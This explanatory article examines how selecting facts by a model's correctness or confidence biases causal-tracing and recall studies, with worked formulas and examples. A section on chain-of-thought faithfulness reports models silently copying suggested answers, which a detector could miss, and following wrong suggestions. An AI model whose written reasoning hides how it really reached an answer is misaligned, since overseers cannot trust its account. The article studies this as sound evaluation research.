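# Sample selection bias in evaluations of language model factual knowledge

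## How facts are chosen and measured in a causal study

Sample selection bias occurs when the cases in a study differ systematically from the cases the researchers want to draw conclusions about. It can affect research on factual knowledge in language models. Researchers studying how a model recalls facts usually analyse only the facts it answers correctly, or with enough confidence. Sometimes they also keep only the kinds of fact, such as capital cities, native languages or company headquarters, for which enough correct answers remain. The sample therefore depends partly on the model's answers, and two models tested on the same dataset are usually studied on different facts.

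Much of this research is causal, meaning that researchers alter something inside the model and observe how its answer changes. A selection rule's effect on such a study depends on how the researchers turn a fact into a number.

### From a fact to a probability

Causal studies usually start with a fact triple, made up of a subject, a relation and an object. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example (Tokyo, capital of, Japan). To turn triples into text that a language model can take as input, researchers write a template for each relation, with a gap for the subject and ending just before the object. For example, filling the template "{} plays the sport of" with "LeBron James" gives a prompt whose correct continuation is "basketball".

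*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a dataset of factual prompts that later studies have used heavily. It holds 21,919 records, an average of about 645 per relation. The records cover 20,391 subjects but only 749 objects, which means many subjects share an answer.

A model receives a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is converted to a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL, the model Meng and colleagues mainly studied). Each layer adds two contributions to these numbers. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, processes each token separately. The running total for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden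 state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The measure of interest is the probability of the correct object, such as "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown".

### Causal tracing

That probability shows how strongly the model favours an answer, but not which part of the network produced it. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to identify that part. The method damages the input and then repairs one internal state at a time, using three kinds of run.

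In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record every hidden state and the probability of the correct object.

In the corrupted run, Meng and colleagues add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise is three times the normal spread of the embeddings, and they repeat the run with ten different draws for each prompt. The rest of the sentence stays intact, so the model still receives the words "is in downtown" but loses much of the information about which landmark is meant. The probability of "Seattle" usually falls.

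The third run uses the corrupted input again, but the researchers replace the hidden state at one token and one layer with the corresponding state from the clean run, and the later layers compute from there. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, that state carried information needed for the prediction. Repeating the run for every token and layer maps where in the network this information is found.

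Two subtractions summarise the result. Write P(clean), P(corrupted) and P(restored) for the probability of the correct object in the three runs. The total effect is what the damage costs:

TE = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

The indirect effect of a hidden state is what its repair wins back:

IE = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 60% in the clean run, 10% after corruption and 35% after one state is repaired. The total effect is then 50 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. Papers usually report the averages of these effects over many prompts, called the average total effect and the average indirect effect.

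A fact that starts at a probability of 5% can lose at most five percentage points, however well the model retrieves it, so facts with high starting probabilities tend to count for more in a raw average. Some researchers therefore divide the indirect effect by the total effect. The result, called the normalised indirect effect, is the share of the loss that the repair recovers, which is 50% in the illustration. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compute this share for each fact and then average the shares, because the amount of damage the noise does varies widely between the models they compare.

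Causal tracing tests whether restoring a clean state is enough to recover an answer, not whether the model needs that state. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical circuit in which a later component works only if two earlier components both supply the right signal. Restoring either earlier component alone would not recover the answer, so both would appear irrelevant. A low indirect effect is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no role.

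### The GPT-2 XL experiment

To select prompts that GPT-2 XL "knew", Meng and colleagues gave the model facts from CounterFact and let it continue the text greedily, always taking the most probable next token. They kept a fact if the continuation named the correct object before any other capitalised word. They then used the text up to the object as the prompt and sampled 1,000 such prompts at random.

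The rule allowed the model to produce some words of its own before the answer. In an invented example, if the model continued "The Space Needle is in" with "downtown Seattle", the prompt for the experiment would include "downtown". The check for rival answers also depended on capital letters, so it could miss lowercase ones. For a CounterFact question about a field of work with the answer "physics", a continuation that mentioned medicine before physics would have passed.

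Because the continuation was greedy, the correct token must have been the most probable one at the point where it appeared. Its probability was often low, however, averaging 27.0% across the 1,000 prompts. A fact counted as "known" in this experiment if the model produced the right answer under this particular procedure, even if it gave that answer a low probability. Some of the answers may owe more to a surface cue, such as a national-sounding name, than to a stored fact.

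Meng and colleagues report that corrupting the subject cut the average probability from 27.0% to 8.47%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject. Restoring one hidden state out of the hundreds in the grid therefore recovered a little under half of the average loss. An appendix gives the restored probability at that layer as 15.0%, which may be a slip, since a rise of 8.7 points from 8.47% would give about 17.2%. The 15.0% figure fits the separate peak of 6.6 points for MLP outputs.

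That MLP result, which came from repairing ten neighbouring layers at once, was the most important for what followed. The effect for attention at the same token was only 1.6%. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored properties of a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers carries the information to the end of the prompt.

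They then ran the same prompts through two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, after removing prompts for which the larger model predicted a different word. The pattern looked similar. But the facts had already been limited to those GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, so the comparison excluded any that only the larger models could predict.

Later work suggests that the 2022 numbers are out of date. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared corrupting GPT-2 XL's prompts with noise and replacing the subject with a comparable one (the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower). On the same 145 pairs of prompts, the peak in the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur in ordinary use, but they do not call the noise results illusory. *Factual Retrieval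 in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that, for most of the facts examined, at least one alternative set of layers suffices to retrieve the answer, which is hard to reconcile with a single site of recall.

The method is still in use. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that noise-based tracing had become uncommon, but Park and Jo applied it two years later to models that generate text by filling in masked words. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) sets out the same three runs and indirect effect for a model that handles both speech and text.

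### The usual order of selection

Most studies narrow their facts by applying selection rules in roughly the same sequence, although few describe it as a sequence. They start with a pool of candidate facts, drop those that do not fit the experiment's format, test the rest for correctness or confidence, discard groups that have become too small, and analyse what is left.

Format limits come first because researchers can apply many of them before the model has answered anything. The most common limit is that the object must be a single token, so that one probability captures the whole answer. The share of objects that meet this requirement depends on the dataset. Under the tokeniser of one of the models Park and Jo studied, 20,442 of 20,877 target objects in CounterFact are single tokens (about 98%), compared with 8,815 of 53,287 in KAMEL (about 17%).

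Scoring only the first token of a longer answer avoids the loss but creates another problem. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) asked a model where people had studied. Its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 subjects, which gives little information about the institution. Their study also had to restrict the type of subject, because its prompt, "{} is known for", makes sense for a person or a country but not for a verb. They set a rule in advance that kept 28 of the 47 relations in their dataset.

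Requiring the model to answer correctly or confidently usually removes far more facts. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), which assembled those 47 relations, kept only the facts that each model answered correctly. For GPT-J, this reduced 9,696 factual examples to 4,652. The share removed varied by relation and model. Of 298 facts about company chief executives, GPT-J answered about 90 correctly on average, GPT-2 XL about 15, and LLaMA-13B about 156.

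In the same study, Hernandez and colleagues needed at least eight correct examples per relation to fit their approximation (five for LLaMA-13B), and they did not analyse a relation for a model with fewer. They therefore excluded presidents' birth years for GPT-2 XL. They also excluded this relation for LLaMA-13B, in that case because its tokeniser splits a year into separate digits.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they selected facts for *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, which send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, or experts. Starting from the full CounterFact pool in random order, they required the correct object and the foil, a wrong answer chosen in advance, to be a single token each. The correct answer's logit, the raw score that a model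 turns into a probability, had to exceed the foil's by at least 1.0, which makes the correct answer at least about 2.7 times as probable. Corrupting the subject had to reduce that lead by at least 0.5.

Selection stopped once each model had 256 usable cases, which took 390 records for Qwen3 (a 65.6% yield) and 581 for Mixtral (44.1%). Under both thresholds, the correct answer has to rank above only one rival answer and need not be the model's first choice. The second threshold also selects facts by the size of their total effect, so the corruption necessarily works on the retained facts.

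### Why researchers filter

There are good reasons for these rules. If a model never gives the correct answer, the probability it assigns to that answer is already close to zero, so corruption can barely lower it and a repair has almost nothing to restore. Any small change is hard to interpret because it may be unrelated to recall. Meng and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried weaker noise, which made the total effects so small that the indirect effects were hard to make out.

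Normalising makes the difficulty worse because it divides by the total effect, which can be very small. Suppose the correct answer to a factual prompt has a probability of 0.4% in the clean run, 0.3% after corruption and 0.5% after a repair. The normalised indirect effect is 200%, even though the probability changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. A few such facts can dominate an average.

Requiring a minimum number of facts per relation reduces ordinary sampling noise, because the standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of facts. If effects within a relation have a standard deviation of 20 points (again an invented figure), the standard error is about 9 points for an average over five facts and 2 points for an average over 100. If a ranking of relations includes many groups of five, the order will mostly reflect sampling noise.

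Whether a study needs a correctness test depends on its question. Rohweder and colleagues asked how well a simple linear formula reproduces the model's own first answer, right or wrong, so they could score every fact in their 28 relations. A study of how a model recalls true facts does need one, because a wrong answer involves no successful recall to trace.

### Two separate questions

A causal experiment on selected facts can show whether the intervention affected the retained prompts. Choosing the prompts beforehand does not spoil the comparison, because the researchers set the internal state themselves and compare damaged and repaired runs of the same prompt. A partial exception arises when researchers use the same noisy measurement for both selection and analysis. Lu and colleagues used one draw of noise per case both to decide whether the case qualified and to measure the effects, so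 if a case qualified only because its draw was unusually damaging, that draw carried over into the analysis. They list the single draw as a limitation.

Selection matters a great deal to the second question, which is whether the result holds for other facts, especially the target population, the set of facts the researchers want to describe. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this family of methods supports no claims about a model's behaviour outside the distribution of prompts tested. Yet conclusions tend to be broader than samples. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any fact could be stored in any one of the middle MLP layers, but their tracing evidence came from prompts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues counted 1,209 such prompts in CounterFact, equal to about 5.5% of the dataset's records. That percentage is a true pass rate only if the researchers tried every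 record.

Differences between retained and excluded facts do not bias the result if the effect under study is the same in both groups. There is some reason to doubt that it is the same. Park and Jo note that tracing tends to give sharper peaks for facts to which a model assigns high probability, so they repeated their comparison of models within matched bands of probability. If sharpness rises with confidence, a sample of confident answers will make recall look more localised than it is across the target population. The selection gap is the difference between the sample average and the population average.

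Lu and colleagues tested part of this by halving both thresholds, collecting 512 cases per model and repeating the analysis. Only 15 of the 256 cases they used for validation had also been in the original, stricter sample. The main pattern held, with one expert in Qwen3 still making a distinctive contribution and the expert they had singled out in Mixtral still not making one. This is decent evidence that the finding does not depend on the exact thresholds. The test does not cover answers longer than one token, or facts on which the model prefers the foil, because both samples exclude them.

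## How a selection rule changes an average result

Whether a sample of facts is biased depends on which facts the researchers want to describe, so the first step is to name the target population. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study aims to measure its estimand. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), written for sociologists, presents a precise statement of the estimand as the link between statistical evidence and theory. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers who study the internal workings of language models to state their estimands precisely, along with the conditions under which their conclusions transfer.

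Researchers might use CounterFact to study different sets of facts. If they want to describe every fact in the dataset, the records a model answers correctly are only a sample, and possibly an unrepresentative one. If they want to describe only the facts the model knows, removing wrong answers gives them that set, provided their test really separates known facts from unknown ones. Adding a confidence threshold would leave only a sample of that set, because it removes facts the model knows but answers with low confidence. If they want to describe the facts people ask chatbots about, even the full dataset may be a poor sample.

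Averaging a result over the target population also requires the result to be defined for the excluded facts. The normalised indirect effect is undefined when corruption leaves the answer's probability unchanged, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. If the target population contains such facts, it has no average normalised effect, and researchers must choose another measure or narrow the target.

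### The selection gap

Suppose the target population is the whole candidate pool. Let Y be the result for one fact, such as the indirect effect of a given layer, and let S be 1 if the fact is retained and 0 if it is excluded. E[ ] is the average over this population.

The population average is E[Y]. To find the retained average, multiply each result by S, which leaves the retained results as they are and turns the excluded ones into zeros. Dividing the average of these products, E[YS], by the share of facts retained, P(S = 1), gives the retained average. Subtracting the population average gives the selection gap:

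Gap = E[YS] / P(S = 1) − E[Y]

= (E[YS] − E[Y] × P(S = 1)) / P(S = 1)

= Cov(Y, S) / P(S = 1)

The last step uses the definition of covariance, since the average of S is P(S = 1). If facts with larger results are more likely to pass the selection rule, the covariance is positive and the retained average is too high, while a negative covariance makes it too low. The covariance is divided by the retention rate, so a given covariance produces a larger gap when fewer facts pass.

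Survey statisticians use the same formula. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), not the Meng who introduced causal tracing, derives it. The formula holds for any sample, random or not, because it only rewrites the difference between two averages. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) starts from the same formula for large datasets that were not randomly sampled.

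The gap also equals the share of facts excluded multiplied by the difference between the retained and excluded averages, so a rule that excludes more facts can distort the result more. Given the shares of facts lost to the single-token rule in Park and Jo's study, the gap would be about 2% of that difference in CounterFact and 83% in KAMEL.

Meng also splits the gap into three factors:

Gap = correlation of Y and S × √(share excluded / share retained) × standard deviation of Y

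The middle factor depends only on the share of facts kept. In the study by Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J answered about 48% of the factual examples correctly, which gives a factor of about 1.04. If the researchers tried every CounterFact record, 5.5% passed the original GPT-2 XL test, which gives a factor of about 4.1. With a correlation of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (both invented), the gaps would be about 2 and 8 points. In practice, the correlation is unlikely to stay the same when researchers tighten a rule, so the retention rate alone cannot predict the gap.

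Collecting more facts under the same selection rule narrows the confidence interval around the retained average but does not move that average towards the population average. Meng illustrates the same problem with a survey of the 2016 US presidential election, in which the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. With that correlation, a sample of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400, and both would have a typical error of around 2.5 percentage points.

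The gap is zero whenever the covariance is zero. This happens if every fact passes, because S then never varies, or if the effect is the same for every fact, because Y then never varies. It also happens if both vary but are uncorrelated, as they would be on average if the researchers chose facts at random. The same sample can have no gap on one measure and a large gap on another. For example, 1,000 prompts might represent the population well for the effect at layer 15 but badly for the effect at layer 30.

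Research on circuits, the sets of internal connections that researchers identify as carrying out a task, suggests that effects are unlikely to be identical across inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes 32 variants of four tasks, including arithmetic and tracking which property belongs to which entity. Only 43 of 136 pairs of variants had circuits that each reproduced the model's behaviour on the other variant. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first entity in a prompt scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The variants differ in wording and structure, not in whether the model knows a fact, so these results don't establish that retained and excluded facts differ, but they make it risky to assume that one mechanism serves every prompt in a task.

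### A worked example

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 facts, 400 concern popular subjects and 600 concern rare ones. Repairing one layer of the model has an effect of 0.6 on every popular fact and 0.3 on every rare fact. Researchers keep only the facts the model answers correctly, which are 80% of the popular facts and 20% of the rare ones.

| | Facts | Effect | Retained | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
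| Popular | 400 | 0.6 | 320 | 80 |
| Rare | 600 | 0.3 | 120 | 480 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.42 (average) | 440 | 560 |

The population average is (400 × 0.6 + 600 × 0.3) / 1,000 = 0.42. The retained average is (320 × 0.6 + 120 × 0.3) / 440, or about 0.518, which is about 0.098 higher.

The covariance formula gives the same answer. The retained facts have a total effect of 228, so E[YS] is 228 / 1,000 = 0.228. The covariance is 0.228 − 0.42 × 0.44 = 0.0432, and dividing it by the retention rate of 0.44 gives 0.098.

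Every measurement in this example is correct, including the average of 0.518 for the 440 retained facts. The error is treating that as the average for all 1,000 facts. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* (Mathur and Shpitser, 2024) draws the same distinction for medical studies, where an estimate can be correct for the people in the sample but differ from the true effect in the wider population.

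Selection can also create a difference between two models' average effects. Suppose a larger model has the same effects as the first, 0.6 for every popular fact and 0.3 for every rare fact, but answers 60% of the rare facts correctly instead of 20%. The selection rule retains 320 popular facts and 360 rare ones for this model, and their average effect is about 0.441. A researcher comparing this with the first model's 0.518 would conclude that the layer matters less in the larger model, although repairing it has the same effect on every fact in both models.

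Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning carries the same risk if researchers test each version only on the facts it answers correctly. Mathur and Shpitser describe a similar case in which a company offers flexible working to reduce sick days and then studies its current employees. If the programme leads more people with chronic illnesses to stay, the number of sick days reflects both the programme's effect on individuals and the change in who works there. Fine-tuning could likewise add many rare facts to the sample and lower the average effect without changing how the model retrieves any fact it already answered correctly.

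### Splitting the gap between and within groups

Researchers often want to know how much of a gap comes from a feature they can measure, such as popularity. They can divide the facts into groups, or strata, and split the covariance into two parts. Writing D for the stratum a fact belongs to, the law of total covariance gives:

Cov(Y, S) = Cov(E[Y | D], E[S | D]) + E[Cov(Y, S | D)]

The first, between-stratum part is the covariance calculated after replacing each fact's result and retention with the averages for its stratum. It is positive if strata with larger average effects also have higher retention rates. The second part is the average covariance within strata, which is positive if retained facts tend to have larger effects than other facts in their stratum. Dividing each part by P(S = 1) gives its contribution to the gap.

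In the worked example, the whole gap lies between strata because every popular fact has an effect of 0.6 and every rare fact has an effect of 0.3. If effects instead vary within each stratum around those same averages, the retained facts can have different averages from their strata. For example, if the 320 retained popular facts average 0.62 and the 120 retained rare facts average 0.35, the retained average rises to about 0.546 and the gap to 0.126. The between-stratum part is still 0.098, about 78% of the gap, and the remaining 0.028 lies within strata.

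The 78% between-stratum share includes the influence of anything that varies with popularity, so it doesn't show that popularity caused 78% of the gap. For example, popular subjects may also have shorter names or appear more often in relations that are easy to guess. Dividing the same facts by another feature would give a different share, and making each fact its own stratum would give 100% by construction. The two parts can also have opposite signs, in which case one share exceeds 100% and the other is negative.

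The popular and rare facts show how selection can bias an average effect simply by changing the mix of cases. *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* describes the same kind of bias in studies that use genetic differences to estimate the effects of risk factors. When a characteristic changes the size of a causal effect and also influences who enters the sample, its distribution differs between the sample and the population, and so does the average effect.

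### Collider bias

Selection can also distort relationships between features of facts. A collider is a variable that two other variables both influence. If researchers look only at cases where a collider has one particular value, they can find an association between its causes that does not exist in the full population. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) traces many selection biases in epidemiology to this structure.

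Answering correctly is a collider if a model can reach the right answer either from memory or by guessing from a surface cue. In another invented pool of 1,000 facts, the model has memorised half, and half have an answer it can guess. The two properties are independent, so 250 facts are both memorised and guessable, 250 are only memorised, 250 are only guessable, and 250 are neither. The model answers correctly when a fact has at least one of the properties, so it gets 750 right.

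In the full pool, the model has memorised 50% of the guessable facts and 50% of the others. Among the facts it answers correctly, it has still memorised 50% of the guessable ones but all of the others, because it had no other way to get those right. Selecting only correct answers therefore lowers the correlation between being guessable and being memorised from 0 to −0.5.

Selecting only the facts a model answers correctly could produce a false finding about mechanisms. Suppose that repairing an MLP layer has an effect of 0.5 on memorised facts and 0.1 on the rest, and that guessability makes no difference to the effect. In the full pool, guessable and unguessable facts both average 0.3. Among the correct answers, guessable facts average 0.3 and unguessable facts average 0.5. A researcher might conclude that a surface cue reduces the model's use of the layer, even though the selection rule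 causes the whole difference.

Selection can also distort associations across facts, such as a correlation between the strength of a cue and the size of an effect. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) write in *Collider scope* that health researchers accept that selection distorts estimates of how common something is, but often assume that it has little influence on associations. They argue that collider bias can make this assumption wrong.

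Excluding some prompts does not change the measured effect on each retained prompt. If repairing the layer raised the probability of the right answer by 0.5 on one retained prompt, that result holds regardless of the excluded prompts.

The strength and even the direction of collider bias depend on how the two causes combine. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, analyse selection models of the form:

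log P(S = 1 | X, Y) = δ0 + δ1X + δ2Y + δ3XY

X and Y are any two variables that influence selection. If Y is a yes-or-no variable, selection multiplies the odds ratio between X and Y by exp(δ3). This bias disappears when δ3 is zero, that is, when the amount by which each variable multiplies the chance of selection doesn't depend on the other.

For example, suppose the chance of retention is 80% for facts that are both memorised and guessable, 40% for facts with only one of these properties and 20% for facts with neither. Each property doubles the chance, so the two remain independent in the retained sample. If the chances were 90%, 20% and 10%, the two properties would be positively associated in the retained sample, with an odds ratio of 2.25. A strict confidence threshold might produce a positive association if the model were rarely confident without both memory and a cue. The rule that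 the model answers correctly whenever a fact has either property, and never otherwise, is an extreme case that produces a negative association.

### Correctness filtering in studies of written reasoning

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) is the closest formal treatment of correctness filtering in language models. It is about whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects the computation that produces its answer. Its algebra also applies to factual recall, but the size of the gap it reports does not, because Pan and Pan used different tasks and measured a different outcome.

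The paper's causal model has seven variables: the task's difficulty, whether the language model has a shortcut to the answer, whether it relies on its written reasoning, whether that reasoning is correct, whether the answer is correct, whether the researchers intervene, and whether the answer then changes as it should (compliance). Filtering on correctness can affect average compliance in two ways. First, if difficult tasks have both lower accuracy and lower compliance, the filter selects easier tasks, much as the filter in the worked example selected popular facts. Second, the filter conditions on a collider, because reliance on reasoning and the availability of a shortcut both influence correctness.

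Pan and Pan derive a gap equal to the covariance of compliance and correctness divided by the share of correct answers. This is the selection gap formula with different names. They also derive a version based on the model's underlying tendencies to answer correctly and to comply, which requires compliance and correctness to be independent once the model's strategy, the difficulty and the intervention are fixed. They point out that their causal model does not guarantee this independence, since the quality of the written reasoning can influence both.

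To relate common practice to the formula, Pan and Pan examined 18 papers on faithfulness and related evaluations. They recorded the selection rule for each analysis, because one paper can use several. For instance, Bogdan and colleagues used only correct reasoning in an analysis of the MMLU benchmark but balanced correct and incorrect reasoning in one of the MATH benchmark. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for shortcuts only in correct answers to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. Other papers used different rules, such as keeping the cases where a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, and several averaged over all cases. Pan and Pan chose the 18 papers for comparison, so the review can't show how widespread correctness filtering is.

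Pan and Pan's main experiment used arithmetic problems made of integer operations, in which later steps depend on earlier results. They intervened by replacing one intermediate value with a new number. A program then recalculated the correct answer, and the model counted as complying if it gave that answer. Since the program could do this for every problem, Pan and Pan could measure compliance even where the model had answered the original problem incorrectly, which is information that studies lack if they keep only correct answers.

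They tested four models that made some errors:

| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Compliance, all | Compliance, correct only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

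GLM-5.3 provides most of the evidence. It complied on 299 of the 515 original problems it had answered correctly (58.1%) and on 208 of the 485 it had answered incorrectly. Its compliance over all 1,000 problems was therefore 50.7%, which is 7.4 percentage points lower than on the correctly answered problems alone. For two of the other models, the interval for this gap includes zero. When all four models are pooled, the odds of compliance were 1.7 times as high when the original answer was correct, and the association remained detectable without GLM-5.3. Two further models answered every original problem correctly, so selection excluded nothing and their gap was zero.

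Filtering also changed the order of the models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest compliance over all problems but the third highest when only correct answers were included. The differences are too small, given the sample sizes, to establish a real change in order.

The design made some positive gap likely. The model received the edited problem as a separate task, so complying meant solving a second problem closely related to the first, and a model that can solve one can often solve the other. The link between answering a factual prompt correctly and the effect of repairing a hidden state is less direct, and it could be weaker, stronger or even negative.

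Pan and Pan then grouped the problems by how many operations could be edited. For GLM-5.3, differences between these groups accounted for 42.8% of the gap (interval 26.8% to 69.1%), or about 3.1 of the 7.4 points. The other 4.2 points lay within groups and remain unexplained. When they grouped the same records by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the between-group share was only 26.6%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share by operation count was 21.9%, but the interval of −39% to 112% is too wide to be informative.

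The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. GLM-5.3 complied on 92% of problems with one operation and 32% of those with seven, but on 55% of those with eleven. Pan and Pan suggest that the largest problems may have contained long sequences that were easier to follow than branching ones, or that the rise may be chance. They therefore treat the 42.8% as a description of the data, not as the causal contribution of difficulty. Reweighting by operation count left most of the gap.

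The experiment provides no direct evidence of collider bias. Many problems came with a suggested answer that the model could copy, and under neutral wording the detector found no copying. However, the detector could miss a model that silently copied a correct suggestion, and 72% of the suggestions were correct. In a separate test with more forceful wording, GLM-5.3 copied the suggestion in 5 of 50 cases. All five suggestions were correct, so the answers passed the correctness filter. When Pan and Pan told DeepSeek-V4-Pro to rely on the suggestion, it followed a wrong one in 12 of 12 cases, and the filter would have removed them all. A correctness filter can therefore keep cases in which the model copied a correct suggestion while removing those in which it copied a wrong one.

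A simplified version of their theory, which assumes that the model complies exactly when it relies on its reasoning, fits the data poorly. It predicted gaps 6 to 12 times as large as those observed, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash it implied a negative probability of having a shortcut. The covariance formula does not depend on the simplified version's assumptions, so the poor fit does not affect it.

Pan and Pan recommend scoring every case when researchers can measure the outcome for all of them, and otherwise stating that the average covers only correct answers. Even an average over every case can be hard to interpret. The four models complied on 38% to 51% of the problems they had first answered incorrectly, which could reflect partly faithful reasoning or answers that happened to change in the right way. Indirect effects on facts a model gets wrong are similarly ambiguous.

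## Setting a threshold on correctness or confidence

Researchers use at least six tests of whether a model knows a fact, and the same fact can pass one and fail another. Suppose a model is given "The Space Needle is in" and assigns the next word a probability of 40% for "the", 20% for "downtown", 15% for "Seattle" and 1% for "Portland" (invented figures). "Seattle" is not the most probable next word, and its probability is well below 50%. But it is 15 times as probable as "Portland", and a longer continuation might well read "the city of Seattle". Whether a study would include this fact depends on which test it uses.

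### The correct answer as the top token

The simplest test is whether the correct object is the model's most probable next token. Park and Jo used it to choose facts for causal tracing. They started from the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly. For each of their four models, they kept the prompts for which the top token was the whole answer. The test takes one pass through the model and uses the same prompt and probability as the experiment that follows.

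A top token can still have a low probability. For Dream, one of these four models, a third of the retained facts started at a probability below 28%. An uninformed guess is also often right when only a few answers are plausible, as with continents.

The test drops a fact if the model ranks another acceptable word first, as with "the" in the Space Needle example, or if the correct answer is a close second. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that when a model answers wrongly or answers "unsure", the correct answer often still ranks near the top.

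### The correct answer in generated text

Researchers can instead let the model generate a longer continuation and check whether it contains the answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a fact. They counted GPT-J as correct on a CounterFact prompt if the true object appeared in the first 36 tokens it generated greedily. They tried about a tenth of the dataset, and GPT-J was correct on 32.6% of those prompts, which left 652 facts.

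This test allows for filler words and different phrasings, but the answer may appear far from where the experiment measures its probability. For one of their editing experiments, Hase and colleagues also required the correct object to have a probability of at least 2% directly after the prompt, which only 489 of the 652 facts met. For the other quarter of the facts that GPT-J had "completed correctly", the answer's probability was below 2%, so damaging the subject could lower it by less than two percentage points. Meng and colleagues avoided this problem by extending each prompt up to the word before the answer.

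A text search can also count an answer as correct when the prompt negates it. Saynova and colleagues found eight prompts with the word "not" among the 1,209 that GPT-2 XL had passed. One of them ends with "is not the language of the", and "French" was counted as the correct answer.

A text search rejects correct answers that use names the researchers did not list. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and in English. In a pilot, adding alternative names for the answers raised the number of facts counted as known in English from 6 to 30 out of 200. Even with those names, the search disagreed with an independent AI judge on an estimated 4.6% to 13.4% of cases, depending on the model and settings, mostly by rejecting answers that the judge accepted.

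### A probability above a cut-off

A probability cut-off excludes answers to which the model gives a low probability. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used one to study how Pythia 2.8B, a 2023 model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. Each prompt first stated that Tiger Woods plays golf and then asked about another athlete. From several thousand athletes, the team kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Since token probabilities add up to 100%, the correct sport was also the top token in every case.

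The team chose the 50% cut-off so that fewer lucky guesses would pass. If the model picked one of the three sports at random for 1,000 unknown athletes, a test of correctness alone would keep about 333. A model that divides its probability evenly among the three sports gives each at most a third, so its guesses fail the cut-off. But a confident guess based on a surface cue still passes. The team acknowledges that the filter probably introduced some bias.

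Which athletes pass the cut-off also depends on the prompt. Without the Tiger Woods example, Pythia put substantial probability on "his" or "her" as the next word, which left less for the sport. An athlete could therefore fail because of the model's uncertainty about grammar, even if the model has learned the athlete's sport.

A strict selection rule also sets the baseline for later comparisons. When the Google DeepMind team replaced the later part of the model's computation with a simple linear classifier, accuracy fell from 100% to 98%. The baseline was 100% because of the selection rule, and the 98% applies to athletes about whom the model was already confident. The team aimed to explain only this narrow task and did not claim to have explained factual recall in general.

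### A preference over a wrong answer

In a forced-choice test, the model only has to give the correct answer a higher probability than a chosen wrong one. Such a test can detect knowledge in small models that rarely produce a clean answer, and it removes differences in phrasing. The result also depends on the wrong answer chosen, since ranking Seattle above Portland is harder than ranking it above a random noun.

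Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, show how far forced choice and generation can diverge. They mainly studied what models do when a prompt contradicts a memorised fact, but also measured plain recall in 31 models on 2,146 prompts from six relations. The generation test required the correct answer to appear within ten greedily decoded tokens, while the forced-choice test required it to be more probable than one wrong answer.

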